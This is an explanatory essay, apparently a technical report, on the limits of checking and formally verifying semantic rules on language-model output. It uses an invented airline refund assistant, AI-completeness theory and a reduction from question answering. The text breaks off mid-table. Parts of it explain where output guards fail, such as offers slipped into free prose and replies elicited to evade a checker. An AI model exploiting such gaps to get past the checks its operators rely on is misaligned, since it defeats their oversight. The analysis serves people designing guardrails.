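# Checking semantic constraints on open-domain text: AI-completeness and the limits of formally verifying model outputs

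## What it means to check a constraint on generated text

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies and public bodies use these models to answer customers, write code and operate other software, and they usually set rules for the output, such as keeping to a certain format, promising no more than the contract allows, and not misleading anyone. A few lines of code can check the format, but checking whether text is misleading seems to require a reader who understands the subject. One common claim is that checking rules of this second kind on unrestricted text is as hard as building general intelligence. Assessing that claim requires a few terms, mostly from logic and computer science.

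### Constraints and checkers

A constraint is a rule that divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones. If $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite strings of characters, a constraint is the subset $C \subseteq \Sigma^*$ of permitted strings. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, express the same idea as a function that takes any sequence of tokens and returns true or false. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, define the set of forbidden strings instead and call it a policy. The two definitions are interchangeable because each set is the complement of the other. $C$ contains every string that obeys the rule, including strings nobody has written yet, so for most rules of interest it is infinite and cannot be stored as a list. If a rule depends on something outside the reply, such as the customer's question or a price in a database,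 that material has to count as part of the text.

A checker is a procedure that takes a text and a constraint and either passes the text or blocks it. Engineers also call it a "guard", "filter" or "verifier". It can err by passing a forbidden text or by blocking a permitted one. Let $C$ be the set of permitted texts and $P$ the set of texts that the checker passes. The checker is sound if $P \subseteq C$, meaning that it passes no forbidden text. It is exact if $P = C$, meaning that it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.

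Soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Amer and colleagues point out, a guard that blocks every output is sound but useless. Some checkers between that extreme and exactness might be useful. For example, a checker that passes only fifty replies that staff have read and approved is sound if the staff made no mistakes, though it blocks every other acceptable reply.

### A refund assistant and its four rules

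Imagine an airline that uses a language model to answer refund requests on its website. Each reply has two fields, an amount of money and a message to the passenger, and the airline wants every reply to obey four constraints:

- (a) the reply is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data with strict rules about braces, commas and quotation marks;
- (b) the refund offered does not exceed the fare paid;
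- (c) the reply does not contradict the published refund policy;
- (d) the reply does not mislead the passenger.

The example is invented, but the last two rules have a close parallel in a real dispute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal member found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about language models specifically, but it does show what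 a violation of (c) looks like. The chatbot's sentence and the policy page were both well-formed English on the same topic, and a list of banned words would have caught neither. To see the conflict, a reader has to know that "already travelled" means the travel is complete.

Constraint (a) is syntactic because it depends only on the form of the text. A program can check it by reading the reply from left to right and matching the brackets and quotation marks, with no information about what a refund is. The other three are semantic because they depend on what the text means, whether it is true, or what it does. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. Its syntactic constraints limit which tokens may appear at each position, while its semantic constraints concern properties of the whole sequence, such as politeness.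 One of its examples is the remark "he's got some attitude!", whose snarky tone can't be traced to any single token.

Researchers use the term "semantic constraint" in different ways. Suresh and colleagues apply it to any property of a token sequence that an algorithm can test, including whether the sequence is well-formed JSON. Their example of a safety rule is that a text contains no token from a fixed list of toxic ones. Ahmed and colleagues also work on toxicity, but they test for it with a trained neural network that scores the whole text. Neither constraint is quite what a person means when asking a model not to be toxic. The word list misses insults made of ordinary words. The network defines a precise set of acceptable strings, but it may classify some texts differently than a person would.

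Domains can be closed or open, a distinction separate from the one between form and meaning. A closed domain limits texts and rules to a fixed subject, vocabulary and stock of facts, while an open domain has no such limits. Constraint (b) is semantic, since the form of a reply does not reveal what the passenger paid. Yet if the rule covers only the amount field, the domain is closed and the check compares two numbers. If the fare was $420 and the amount field reads 380, the reply passes. If the message field adds, "We will also send you a voucher for half that sum," the offer rises to $570, but a program that reads only the amount field would still pass the reply. The airline can keep the domain closed by forbidding any mention of money in the message or by restricting the message to fixed sentences. Otherwise, checking (b) requires working out what free prose commits the airline to.

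Constraints (c) and (d) both apply to free prose from the start, but they differ from each other. The sentence "Most passengers receive their refund within a week" may be true and consistent with every line of the policy, and still mislead a passenger whose type of ticket takes three months to refund.

### Checking a text, producing one, and proving something about a model

Discussions of guardrails often conflate checking a constraint, enforcing it, and verifying a model. Checking a constraint means determining whether an existing text satisfies it. Enforcing a constraint means producing a text that satisfies it. Verifying a model means establishing something about every text the model might produce.

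An obvious way to enforce a constraint with a checker is to generate replies until one passes. Suresh and colleagues describe this method, known as rejection sampling, as simple and common but wasteful when the constraint is restrictive. If one reply in 200 complies, the airline needs 200 attempts on average, and the reply it sends may still violate the constraint if the checker makes mistakes.

Steering the model while it writes avoids the discarded drafts but raises a difficulty of its own. Suppose the model has written the tokens $y_{1:i}$ and is about to choose the next one. Ahmed and colleagues write the distribution from which it ought to choose as

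$$p(y_{i+1} \mid C,\, y_{1:i}) = \frac{p(y_{i+1} \mid y_{1:i}) \; p(C \mid y_{1:i+1})}{p(C \mid y_{1:i})}$$

The first factor in the numerator is the model's ordinary probability for the next token, which is easy to obtain. The second is the probability that the finished text will satisfy $C$ if the model picks that token. Computing it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, even for a trivial property. For example, we can check whether a finished text ends in the word "love" by looking at its last word, but finding the probability that a text of $T$ tokens will end that way requires summing over roughly $|V|^T$ sequences, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

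So enforcing a constraint can be much harder than checking it, but it can also be much easier. If an airline's assistant answers every request with "Please see our refund policy", it never contradicts the policy, and the airline can know this without a general checker for contradictions.

Verifying the model is a different undertaking again. Suresh and colleagues define it as finding the total probability of compliant responses to a given prompt,

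$$P = \sum_{s \in C} \mu(s)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the model produces the complete response $s$. A guarantee that the model never breaks the rule on that prompt amounts to $P = 1$. Nobody can compute the sum by listing responses. With a toy vocabulary of 15 tokens and five free positions there are already 759,375 sequences, and with a more realistic 50,000 tokens the same five positions give about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The definition also covers a single prompt, while passengers can type whatever they like.

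Evidence about one task does not carry over to another without argument. If a checker gives the right verdict on a thousand sample replies, an airline learns something about how the checker handles replies of that kind, but very little about what its model will write next month. Similarly, a theorem that no checker can be right about every possible text does not rule out a proof about one particular system. Amer and colleagues give the example of an operating-system kernel that researchers have proved correct, even though no procedure can decide the correctness of every program.

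### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that an object, such as a program, a circuit or a single text, satisfies a specification. A specification is a constraint stated precisely enough to be used in a proof. For constraint (b), the specification could be one line saying that the number in the amount field is at most the number in the fare record. The proof would show that the code between the model and the passenger never releases a reply that violates this specification. It would assume that the fare record is correct, that both numbers are in the same currency, and that the payment system pays out the amount in the field.

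Such a remainder exists in every case. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page from the developers of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, lists theirs: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code in the ARM version, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and a proof checker that handled this proof correctly. The developers present the list as a strength, since it replaces trust in many thousands of lines of code with trust in a few things that people can examine. That seems right, provided someone does examine them. The developers add elsewhere that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not cover. This second gap is more troubling for a refund assistant, because an airline can audit its fare records but may have no precise definition of "mislead" to give a prover.

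### Reduction, undecidability and NP-completeness

A constraint is a set of strings, so checking whether a text satisfies it is a decision problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines as the problem of deciding membership in a set. Results about decision problems therefore apply directly to checkers.

A reduction is a method of solving one problem by using a solver for another. If a program can turn any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, then anyone who can solve B can also solve A, so B is at least as hard as A, apart from the work of conversion. To show that checking is hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to checking, not the other way around.

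A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. His result concerns the infinite set of all programs, and the answer is still obvious for many individual ones.

NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, in the sense that all other such problems reduce to them. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A program can check a proposed assignment quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

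Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, shows that deciding whether a set of ambiguous terms has a consistent reading is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Suppose the principles "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy" each have two possible readings, some of which clash. Three such terms give eight combinations to try, and $n$ terms give $2^n$. Young converts any 3-SAT problem into a problem of this kind by turning each variable into an ambiguous term, its two truth values into the term's two readings, and each clause into a restriction on which readings may go together. The result concerns whether rules are consistent with each other, and does not directly address whether a given reply obeys them.

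The claim that NP-complete problems are intractable rests on the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly (P ≠ NP). Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, notes that nobody has proved it since mathematicians posed the question in 1971. The question might be settled soon. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP. Days later, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumors that the laboratories were withholding stronger results.

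### The claim, and three difficulties it can be mistaken for

The strongest fair version of the claim is that if a constraint depends on meaning, and the texts can be on any subject and in any wording, a checker as reliable as a careful, well-informed person would need the full range of human intellectual ability. The argument is that a text can raise any question people can answer, and whether the text meets the constraint can depend on the answer. Computer scientists would then call the checking problem AI-complete, meaning that people can solve it and that every other problem people can solve reduces to it.

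If the claim is right, no small program that an engineer could read and prove correct will reliably check (c) or (d) on free prose. The airline would have to trust a checker about as capable as the model it wanted to check, and about as hard to verify. The claim does not imply that machines cannot do the job, and it does not cover every semantic rule, as the comparison of two numbers in (b) shows.

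That is a difficulty of capability, because the checker has to understand enough. People often defend the claim with facts about other kinds of difficulty, which have different remedies. One of these is computability. The assistant might be able to attach a small program for the passenger to run, under a rule that the program must never transmit a card number. No algorithm would give the right verdict on every possible program, however intelligent the algorithm's designer.

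Another obstacle is that an algorithm may exist but take too long to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two problems about whole numbers that an algorithm can always solve. Euclid's method needs at most 2,000 steps to find out whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor. Finding the factors of one such number by trying every smaller number takes on the order of $10^{400}$ steps, and no known method makes the task practical. A faster computer or a better algorithm can reduce the running time, but neither helps with an undecidable problem.

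The last difficulty is specification, which affects (d) most. Two experienced members of the airline's staff might know all the facts and still disagree about whether the sentence about refunds within a week misleads. A more capable checker would not settle their disagreement, because no one has decided what the rule means. Amer and colleagues observe that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it. Until the airline does so, there is no set $C$ for a checker of (d) to match, and so no answer to whether the checker is exact.

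## AI-completeness: the term, its formal versions and their weaknesses

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete" and gets some of its authority from the resemblance. Complexity theorists can prove that a problem is NP-complete because they have exact definitions of the class NP and of a reduction. Researchers used "AI-complete" for well over a decade before anyone tried to define it that precisely, and the attempts have had problems.

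### A term from the 1980s

Histories usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, but the attribution is poorly documented. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), took it from Wikipedia, and the usual reference for it is Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), a paper on artificial intelligence in foreign-policy analysis. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 dissertation on programs that daydream, where he remarked that solving any one problem in artificial intelligence would lead to solutions to all the others. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because chess was a problem in artificial intelligence at the time, and the programs that later beat the world champion could do little besides play chess.

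By 1991 the term had an entry in Eric Raymond's *Jargon File*, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry, which Yampolskiy quotes, defined an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes a human-level intelligence, and which is "in other words, just too hard". Its examples were seeing and using a natural language as well as a human does. According to the entry, these might look like separable tasks, but "all attempts so far (1991)" had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the tasks seemed to require. The 1993 version repeats this sentence with the year changed to 1993, and the 2003 version gives the year as 2003. The definition therefore rested on a record of failed attempts and a guess at why they failed, rather than on a reduction.

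Stuart Shapiro used the term in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, where he listed four AI-complete areas: natural language understanding, problem solving, knowledge representation and reasoning, and vision. A later revision of his article, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts an area as AI-complete if solving its problem is equivalent to producing a generally intelligent program, and adds learning and robotics to the list. Shapiro included language because people have written down, or could write down, virtually everything they know, and because research had shown that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. A complete language system would therefore be a complete intelligent system.

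This argument has a gap, since having knowledge is not the same as being able to reason with it. Shapiro presumably meant that a program as competent as a native speaker would need both. For vision, the claim is only that general intelligence may be necessary "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough". The same qualification could apply to every item on the list. Counting the cars in a photograph and working out from a photograph why two people at a table are not speaking are both vision tasks, but only the second seems to require general intelligence.

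### Hard until someone solves it

The earliest formal version of AI-completeness came from computer security. A captcha is a test that websites use to tell people from programs, for example by asking the user to read a distorted word. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA* (2003), wanted to show that any program able to pass such a test could also solve a hard problem in artificial intelligence, so they had to define what counts as a hard problem.

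Their AI problem is a triple $(S, D, f)$, where $S$ is a set of instances, $D$ is a probability distribution over them, and $f$ gives the correct answer to each. Some fraction of people, larger than zero, must be able to answer correctly with probability above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[H(x) = f(x)] > \delta$$

Here $H(x)$ is a person's answer to instance $x$. People may take as long as they like, even hundreds of years. A program solves the problem if it answers within a time limit $\tau$ and is right with probability at least $\delta$. The problem is *hard* if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

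We can fit the refund assistant's rule (c), that a reply must not contradict the published policy, into this scheme. $S$ is the set of possible replies, $D$ reflects how often the assistant writes each of them, and $f$ is the correct verdict. Someone has to supply $f$, which is feasible for (c) if the policy is clear, but not yet for (d), the rule against misleading passengers, because the staff do not agree on its meaning. A checker's score also depends on $D$, so a checker that judges 99% of ordinary replies correctly may do much worse on replies that a passenger has deliberately elicited.

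The definition covers only hardness. It does not imply that solving one hard problem would help solve another, so it gives no meaning to "complete". It also makes hardness depend on the date, because a problem can stop being hard without changing. According to *Up to the Challenge*, a news report on the captcha project, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that cracked Gimpy, the captcha Yahoo was using for registration.

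Von Ahn and colleagues warned against reading the definition "with a philosophical eye". They pointed out that nobody can prove that no program can pass a test that people pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program that passes it.

### Charging for the human's share of the work

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, instead included a person in the model of computation. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an idealised computer that can put questions to a human. They measure the work needed to solve a problem as a pair $\langle \Phi_H, \Phi_M \rangle$, with the human's work first and the machine's second.

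Yampolskiy describes several idealised humans in the model. The simplest can instantly decide whether a string belongs to certain sets. Others take time that depends on the length of the question, answer correctly only with some probability, or perform according to their pay.

These choices affect how much work a task requires. Suppose a machine relays a conversation of $n$ sentences to a person who supplies the replies. The machine sends each sentence once if the person remembers the conversation, but if the person forgets everything between turns, it has to send the whole history every time, for a total of $1 + 2 + \dots + n = n(n+1)/2$ sentences, or 5,050 when $n = 100$. If reading takes time, the person's work grows at the same rate.

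This seems to me the most useful of the formal versions for anyone running a checker, because it measures how much human work a task needs, not just whether it needs any. If a program can settle 900 of the airline's 1,000 daily replies and passes 100 to staff, the airline could measure how far a better program reduces the staff's share. But the model takes people's abilities as an input, so someone has to find out by experiment which questions people can answer and how reliably.

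### The Human Oracle and its reductions

Yampolskiy's paper comes closest to the structure of NP-completeness. In complexity theory an oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves every instance of some problem on request. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle takes a string and returns a string, and can compute whatever "the union of all human minds" can compute. An alternative version returns the average decision of human minds as their number goes to infinity. An AI problem is any problem that the Human Oracle can solve, and three definitions follow:

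- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a polynomial-time program could solve it with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

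Showing that a problem is AI-complete requires a first example, and Yampolskiy uses the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a program. The Human Oracle passes by definition. The other half of the proof shows that any problem the oracle can solve can be posed within the test. Each such problem has an input string and an output string, so the judge can give the input as a question and expect the output as the answer.

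The next problem is question answering. A program with a perfect question-answerer can pass the Turing test by turning each of the judge's messages into a question and sending back the answer. Questions must be allowed to refer to earlier ones, because Yampolskiy thought IBM's Watson, the program known for beating human champions at *Jeopardy!*, could already handle questions that don't. The argument extends to speech understanding, because text-to-speech software can read any written question aloud to a speech-understander.

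Programming from a description in ordinary language is AI-hard because the description could ask for a program that responds to a given message as an average person would. A perfect programmer could therefore pass the Turing test. But some assignments may be beyond every human, so programming is not in the set of AI problems.

Given the definitions, these steps work, and the conversions between problems are simple. The argument depends mostly on the Turing test, which is AI-complete mainly because the judge may ask anything. The conclusion is therefore that a machine able to answer any question as people do, including one that takes the questions by voice, has general ability, which few people would have doubted.

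### What fits on a chessboard

Yampolskiy also offers a rule of thumb for testing other problems, which is to check whether every question from a Turing test could be written as an instance of the problem whose solution answers the question. Chess fails because a position on a standard board encodes too little information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most $13^{64} \approx 2 \times 10^{71}$ arrangements. That is about 237 bits, enough for some thirty characters of ordinary text, so a position could not hold the question "Does this reply contradict our refund policy?" or the text of the policy.

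Rule (b), which caps the refund at the fare paid, fails in the same way if it covers only the amount field, since two prices can't encode much. Rule (c) covers free prose, which has no such limit. Room for text is not enough, though. A JSON file can contain any question, but rule (a) requires only that the file be valid, which doesn't depend on the answer.

The rule of thumb excludes chess only because the board has a fixed size. Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that chess on an $n \times n$ board is EXP-complete, which means that every yes-or-no problem solvable in exponential time reduces to it. If a computer could simulate human yes-or-no judgments in exponential time, a fairly weak assumption if brains are ordinary physical systems, then those judgments would reduce to positions on enormous chessboards, and giant chess would be AI-hard.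 Yet a program can solve giant chess by searching many moves ahead, without anything like human understanding. So even if we accept the definitions, a proof that a problem is AI-hard would not establish that solving it takes such understanding.

### The human oracle is not a mathematical object

The bigger problem is that the oracle, the union of all human minds, gives no single answer wherever people disagree. By contrast, 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a list of logical clauses, has one right answer for every input, and anyone can check a proof about it. If the question is whether "Most passengers receive their refund within a week" is misleading, the union contains both a yes and a no. Averaging does not help much, because 55% of people saying yes is not a verdict, and the majority may be wrong on a technical point of fare rules. Yampolskiy acknowledges that answers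 in this area are often ambiguous and suggests other ways of aggregating them, but each would define a different oracle. Shapiro had already noted that no one has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and that there can be none for programs either.

Input length is also a problem, because "polynomial time" describes how the work grows as inputs get longer without limit, while people can judge only texts of limited length. Aaronson observes that it is unclear whether the Turing test makes sense for conversations of arbitrary length, because human conversational capacity is finite.

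Another difficulty is how much equipment the human may use. A person cannot make sense of a video as a string of zeros and ones, so Yampolskiy lets a computer play it. The computer may only convert inputs and outputs, because a person with full use of one could solve problems that no unaided human can. Deciding where conversion ends and problem-solving begins is a matter of judgement.

### Reductions that do all the work

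That boundary matters because a reduction proves little if the conversion itself solves the hard part of the problem. Aaronson's example comes from a philosophical argument that a waterfall computes anything you like, including chess moves, under a suitable interpretation. To get a chess move from the waterfall, you would need a program that encodes the position as a state of the water and decodes the result. That program would almost certainly have to work out the move itself, without any help from the waterfall.

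The same thing happens in ordinary complexity theory. Suppose we define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, as those to which every problem in P reduces in polynomial time. Every problem in P then qualifies, because the reducing program can ignore the oracle and solve the original problem itself. Complexity theorists avoid this by allowing only weaker reductions, such as those computed by programs with very little memory.

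Yampolskiy's definition would have the same flaw if a polynomial-time program could one day do everything that people can do. Every AI problem would then reduce to every other, even ordinary chess would be AI-complete, and the term would no longer distinguish between problems.

Informal uses of the term are more open to objection. Language understanding plausibly reduces to vision, since one can photograph a page of text, and Shapiro counts a printed page as a scene to interpret. To reduce vision to language understanding, a program has to put the picture into words, and describing a picture is most of what seeing it involves. The claim that the two problems are equivalent needs such a conversion, and nobody has written one down.

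### A disputed proof about human-like AI

In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published what they described as a formal proof that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a step in the argument that does not hold. If the proof were valid, learned systems would be unlikely to solve any AI-complete problem.

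The proof concerns a learner that receives samples from a distribution $D$ of situations paired with human behaviour. The learner has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit, that behaves appropriately somewhat more often than chance:

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

$B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $B_s$ the set of appropriate ones in situation $s$, and $\epsilon(n)$ a small margin. The proof reduces a known intractable problem to this one. The intractable problem is to decide from labelled samples whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. A good enough learner would solve it, because you could run the learner on the samples and see whether it beats chance.

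But the proof works only if the learner can handle any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is one highly structured distribution. People's chess moves, for example, mostly obey the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial distributions in the proof. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the argument with "labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The same reasoning then implies that image classification is intractable, although programs do it. It would even rule out learning to sort images by average brightness.

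I find the objection convincing. It leaves open whether human-like AI is tractable, as Guerzhoy says, and a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". The Human Oracle also lacks this definition. Without one, theorems about intractability in general don't apply to the case people care about, and a proof of tractability wouldn't either.

### Tasks that came off the list

Yampolskiy's 2012 list of strong candidates for AI-completeness mixes different kinds of problems. It includes dreaming, foreign policy, choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word, and judging a Turing test, which is a checking task. It also includes machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a similar argument about translation half a century earlier, and LessWrong's *AI-complete* also gives it as a typical example.

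An AI-complete problem is by definition one that people can solve, and the definitions never implied that machines could not solve it. Machines now routinely do several tasks that have been called AI-complete. They translate text, and they write programs from ordinary descriptions, which according to Yampolskiy no program could do in 2012 outside strictly restricted domains. They also write coherent prose, although von Ahn and colleagues remarked in passing in 2003 that the best text generators could not produce a whole paragraph that made sense to a human reader.

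It is less clear what we can conclude about the term from the success of machine translation. Translation may have required broad intelligence, much of which language models have acquired, or most translation may never have required it. Today's general-purpose models translate very well, which supports the first explanation, but dedicated translation programs were already useful when they could do almost nothing else, which supports the second. "Complete" was also supposed to mean human-level performance on every text, including puns and badly drafted contracts, and success on everyday text does not show that systems have reached it.

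A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, regardless of the state of technology. Nothing comparable follows from calling a problem AI-complete. The label sets no lower limit on a solver's running time or program length. It describes the level of capability a solver would need and is not a complexity class in the strict sense. LessWrong's entry similarly says that people usually use the term to convey a problem's difficulty qualitatively.

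Calling rule (c) AI-complete is therefore a prediction about how capable its checker must be. Whether it is right depends on what refund replies can contain and how much a reader must know to judge them.

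## The argument that checking unrestricted meaning requires general intelligence

The main reason to think a checker may need to know almost anything comes from an early argument about machine translation. The argument relies on one short sentence and applies to refund replies with little change.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagines a story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The narrator adds, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between two words. English readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel explains that they know roughly how big these things are, so they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing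 pen. Neither the story nor any dictionary or translation program of the time gave those sizes.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested that one could determine an ambiguous word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A whole book about John might never mention that toy boxes are larger than writing pens, because its author would expect readers to know that. Lists of associated words don't solve the problem either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing sense of "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will wrongly choose the same sense in "The inkstand was in the pen".

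Colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing facts. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary. People also know more facts than any encyclopedia could list, because they infer new ones. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had proposed a way to make it do so in the same circumstances as a person. He therefore claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could find the right sense of "pen" in the story.

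The chairs are a weaker example than the box, because a very short program can derive all those comparisons from the number eight. An infinite supply of facts is therefore not an obstacle in itself. It is harder for a program to recognise that size, rather than colour, is relevant to a sentence about a box.

### From translation to refund replies

Applied to checkers, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

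1. Whether a rule permits a reply can depend on what the reply means to the person reading it, or on whether it is true.
2. Either of these can depend on facts that appear in neither the reply nor the rule.
3. In an open domain, nobody can list in advance the facts and inferences that will matter.
4. A checker that is right in every such case therefore needs the general knowledge and reasoning of a well-informed person.

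Rule (c) of the airline's refund assistant forbids replies that contradict the published policy. Suppose the policy rules out refunds once a journey has begun. A passenger flying from Boston to Seattle writes from a hotel in Denver, where the flights connect, and asks to end the trip there. The assistant replies, "Since you are stopping in Denver, we will refund your whole ticket." To see that this contradicts the policy, a reader has to infer that the passenger has already flown the first leg.

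Rule (d) forbids misleading replies. Suppose a passenger in Auckland asks on a Thursday whether it is too late to claim, and the assistant answers that the airline will accept the claim if the signed paper form reaches its London office by Friday. The answer may be true and consistent with the whole policy, but it misleads because it suggests that the passenger has a realistic chance. To see the problem, a reader must know roughly how long a letter takes to get from New Zealand to England, which is the same kind of knowledge as the sizes of boxes and pens.

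The airline could add notes on stopovers and postal times to its checker, but the next difficult reply might depend on a public holiday. This makes the third premise plausible. However, such examples show only that a checker needs many separate facts. Proving that it needs every ability people have requires a reduction.

### Turning a checker into a question-answerer

This report reconstructs the reduction below from Yampolskiy's published reduction of the Turing test to question answering and a standard technique from complexity theory.

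Suppose that a checker $K$ accepts any constraint written in English, together with a text, and always gives the right verdict. Then a single call to $K$ can answer any yes-or-no question that has an answer, such as "Is a toy box larger than a writing pen?" The constraint is "The text is a correct answer to this question", followed by the question, and the text is "Yes". If $K$ passes the text, the answer is yes, and if $K$ blocks it, the answer is no.

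Longer answers take more calls. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes how to build them. Suppose we need an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula, but our solver only reports whether one exists. We set the first variable to false and use the solver to check whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable. If it is, we keep that value, and otherwise we set the variable to true. We then repeat this for each remaining variable. For $n$ variables this takes about $n$ calls, whereas trying every assignment could take $2^n$ attempts.

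The same method works for text. Let the alphabet have 30 symbols: 26 letters, a space, a comma, a full stop and a mark that ends the answer. Let $q$ be a question with a correct answer of at most 100 symbols, and let $E_q$ be the constraint "The text is the beginning of a correct answer to $q$ of at most 100 symbols". The procedure starts with an empty text $p$ and repeats two steps:

1. Try each symbol $a$ in turn, asking for the verdict $K(E_q, pa)$ on $p$ followed by $a$, until $K$ passes one.
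2. Add that symbol to $p$, and stop if it is the end mark.

At every stage $p$ is the beginning of some correct answer, so the procedure never goes back to change a symbol. It makes at most 30 calls for each of 100 symbols, or 3,000 in total. Trying complete answers one by one could take $30^{100}$ calls, or about $5 \times 10^{147}$. The procedure can make fewer calls by asking whether the next symbol is among the first fifteen in the list, then halving the remaining candidates until one is left. That takes five calls per symbol, or 500 in total. If a question has several correct answers, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", the order of the symbols determines which one the procedure finds.

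Unrestricted checking is therefore at least as hard as unrestricted question answering. Since Yampolskiy reduced the Turing test to question answering, unrestricted checking is also AI-hard by his definition.

The prefix step depends on asking the right kind of yes-or-no question. The University of Toronto's *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) states the general theorem that for any NP-complete problem, a solver for the yes-or-no version is enough to find solutions quickly. The theorem may not hold for problems outside that class. Hadzilacos gives the example of factoring, where a program can quickly determine whether a very large number has factors other than one and itself, even though finding them is impractical. Knowing that factors exist doesn't reveal their digits, so a solver that could determine whether a number has a factor beginning with 73 would be far more useful.

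A checker that could judge only finished answers would not be enough to build long ones, which requires judging unfinished beginnings. A mathematician may be able to check any finished proof without knowing whether the words "Let x be" begin a correct proof of a given theorem in under 100 symbols. To judge that prefix, $K$ may have to find the proof itself. A critic could fairly object that $E_q$ puts the work of answering into the work of checking. The yes-or-no version avoids prefixes, but its constraint is little more than the question restated. The reduction is valid because $K$ must accept any constraint, and it might not apply to a weaker checker.

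"AI-hard" is also a more exact label here than "AI-complete". A problem is AI-complete only if people can solve it, and people can't check some constraints. For example, nobody knows whether "Yes" or "No" satisfies the rule "The text correctly states whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess." If $K$ had to accept only constraints that people can judge, the checking problem would be AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definitions. It would also share the main weakness of those definitions, which is that people sometimes disagree about the right verdict.

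### Which rules can encode a question

The airline needs a checker for only its four rules, not for every possible constraint. A program could apply one of those rules perfectly and be useless for anything else, so the difficulty of checking arbitrary constraints does not by itself show that any particular one is hard to check. The reduction put the question in the constraint, but when the constraint is fixed, the question has to go in the reply.

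Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, which excluded chess, then becomes a test for any single rule. The test is whether there is a mechanical way to turn any given yes-or-no question Q into a reply that the rule permits or forbids depending on the answer to Q. Suppose the passenger paid $420 and the policy rules out claims after travel.

| Rule | A reply built from Q | Does the verdict depend on the answer? |
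|---|---|---|
| (a) The reply is valid JSON | Q, correctly formatted, in the message field | No |
| (b) The refund does not exceed the fare, amount field only | None, since the field holds only a number | No |
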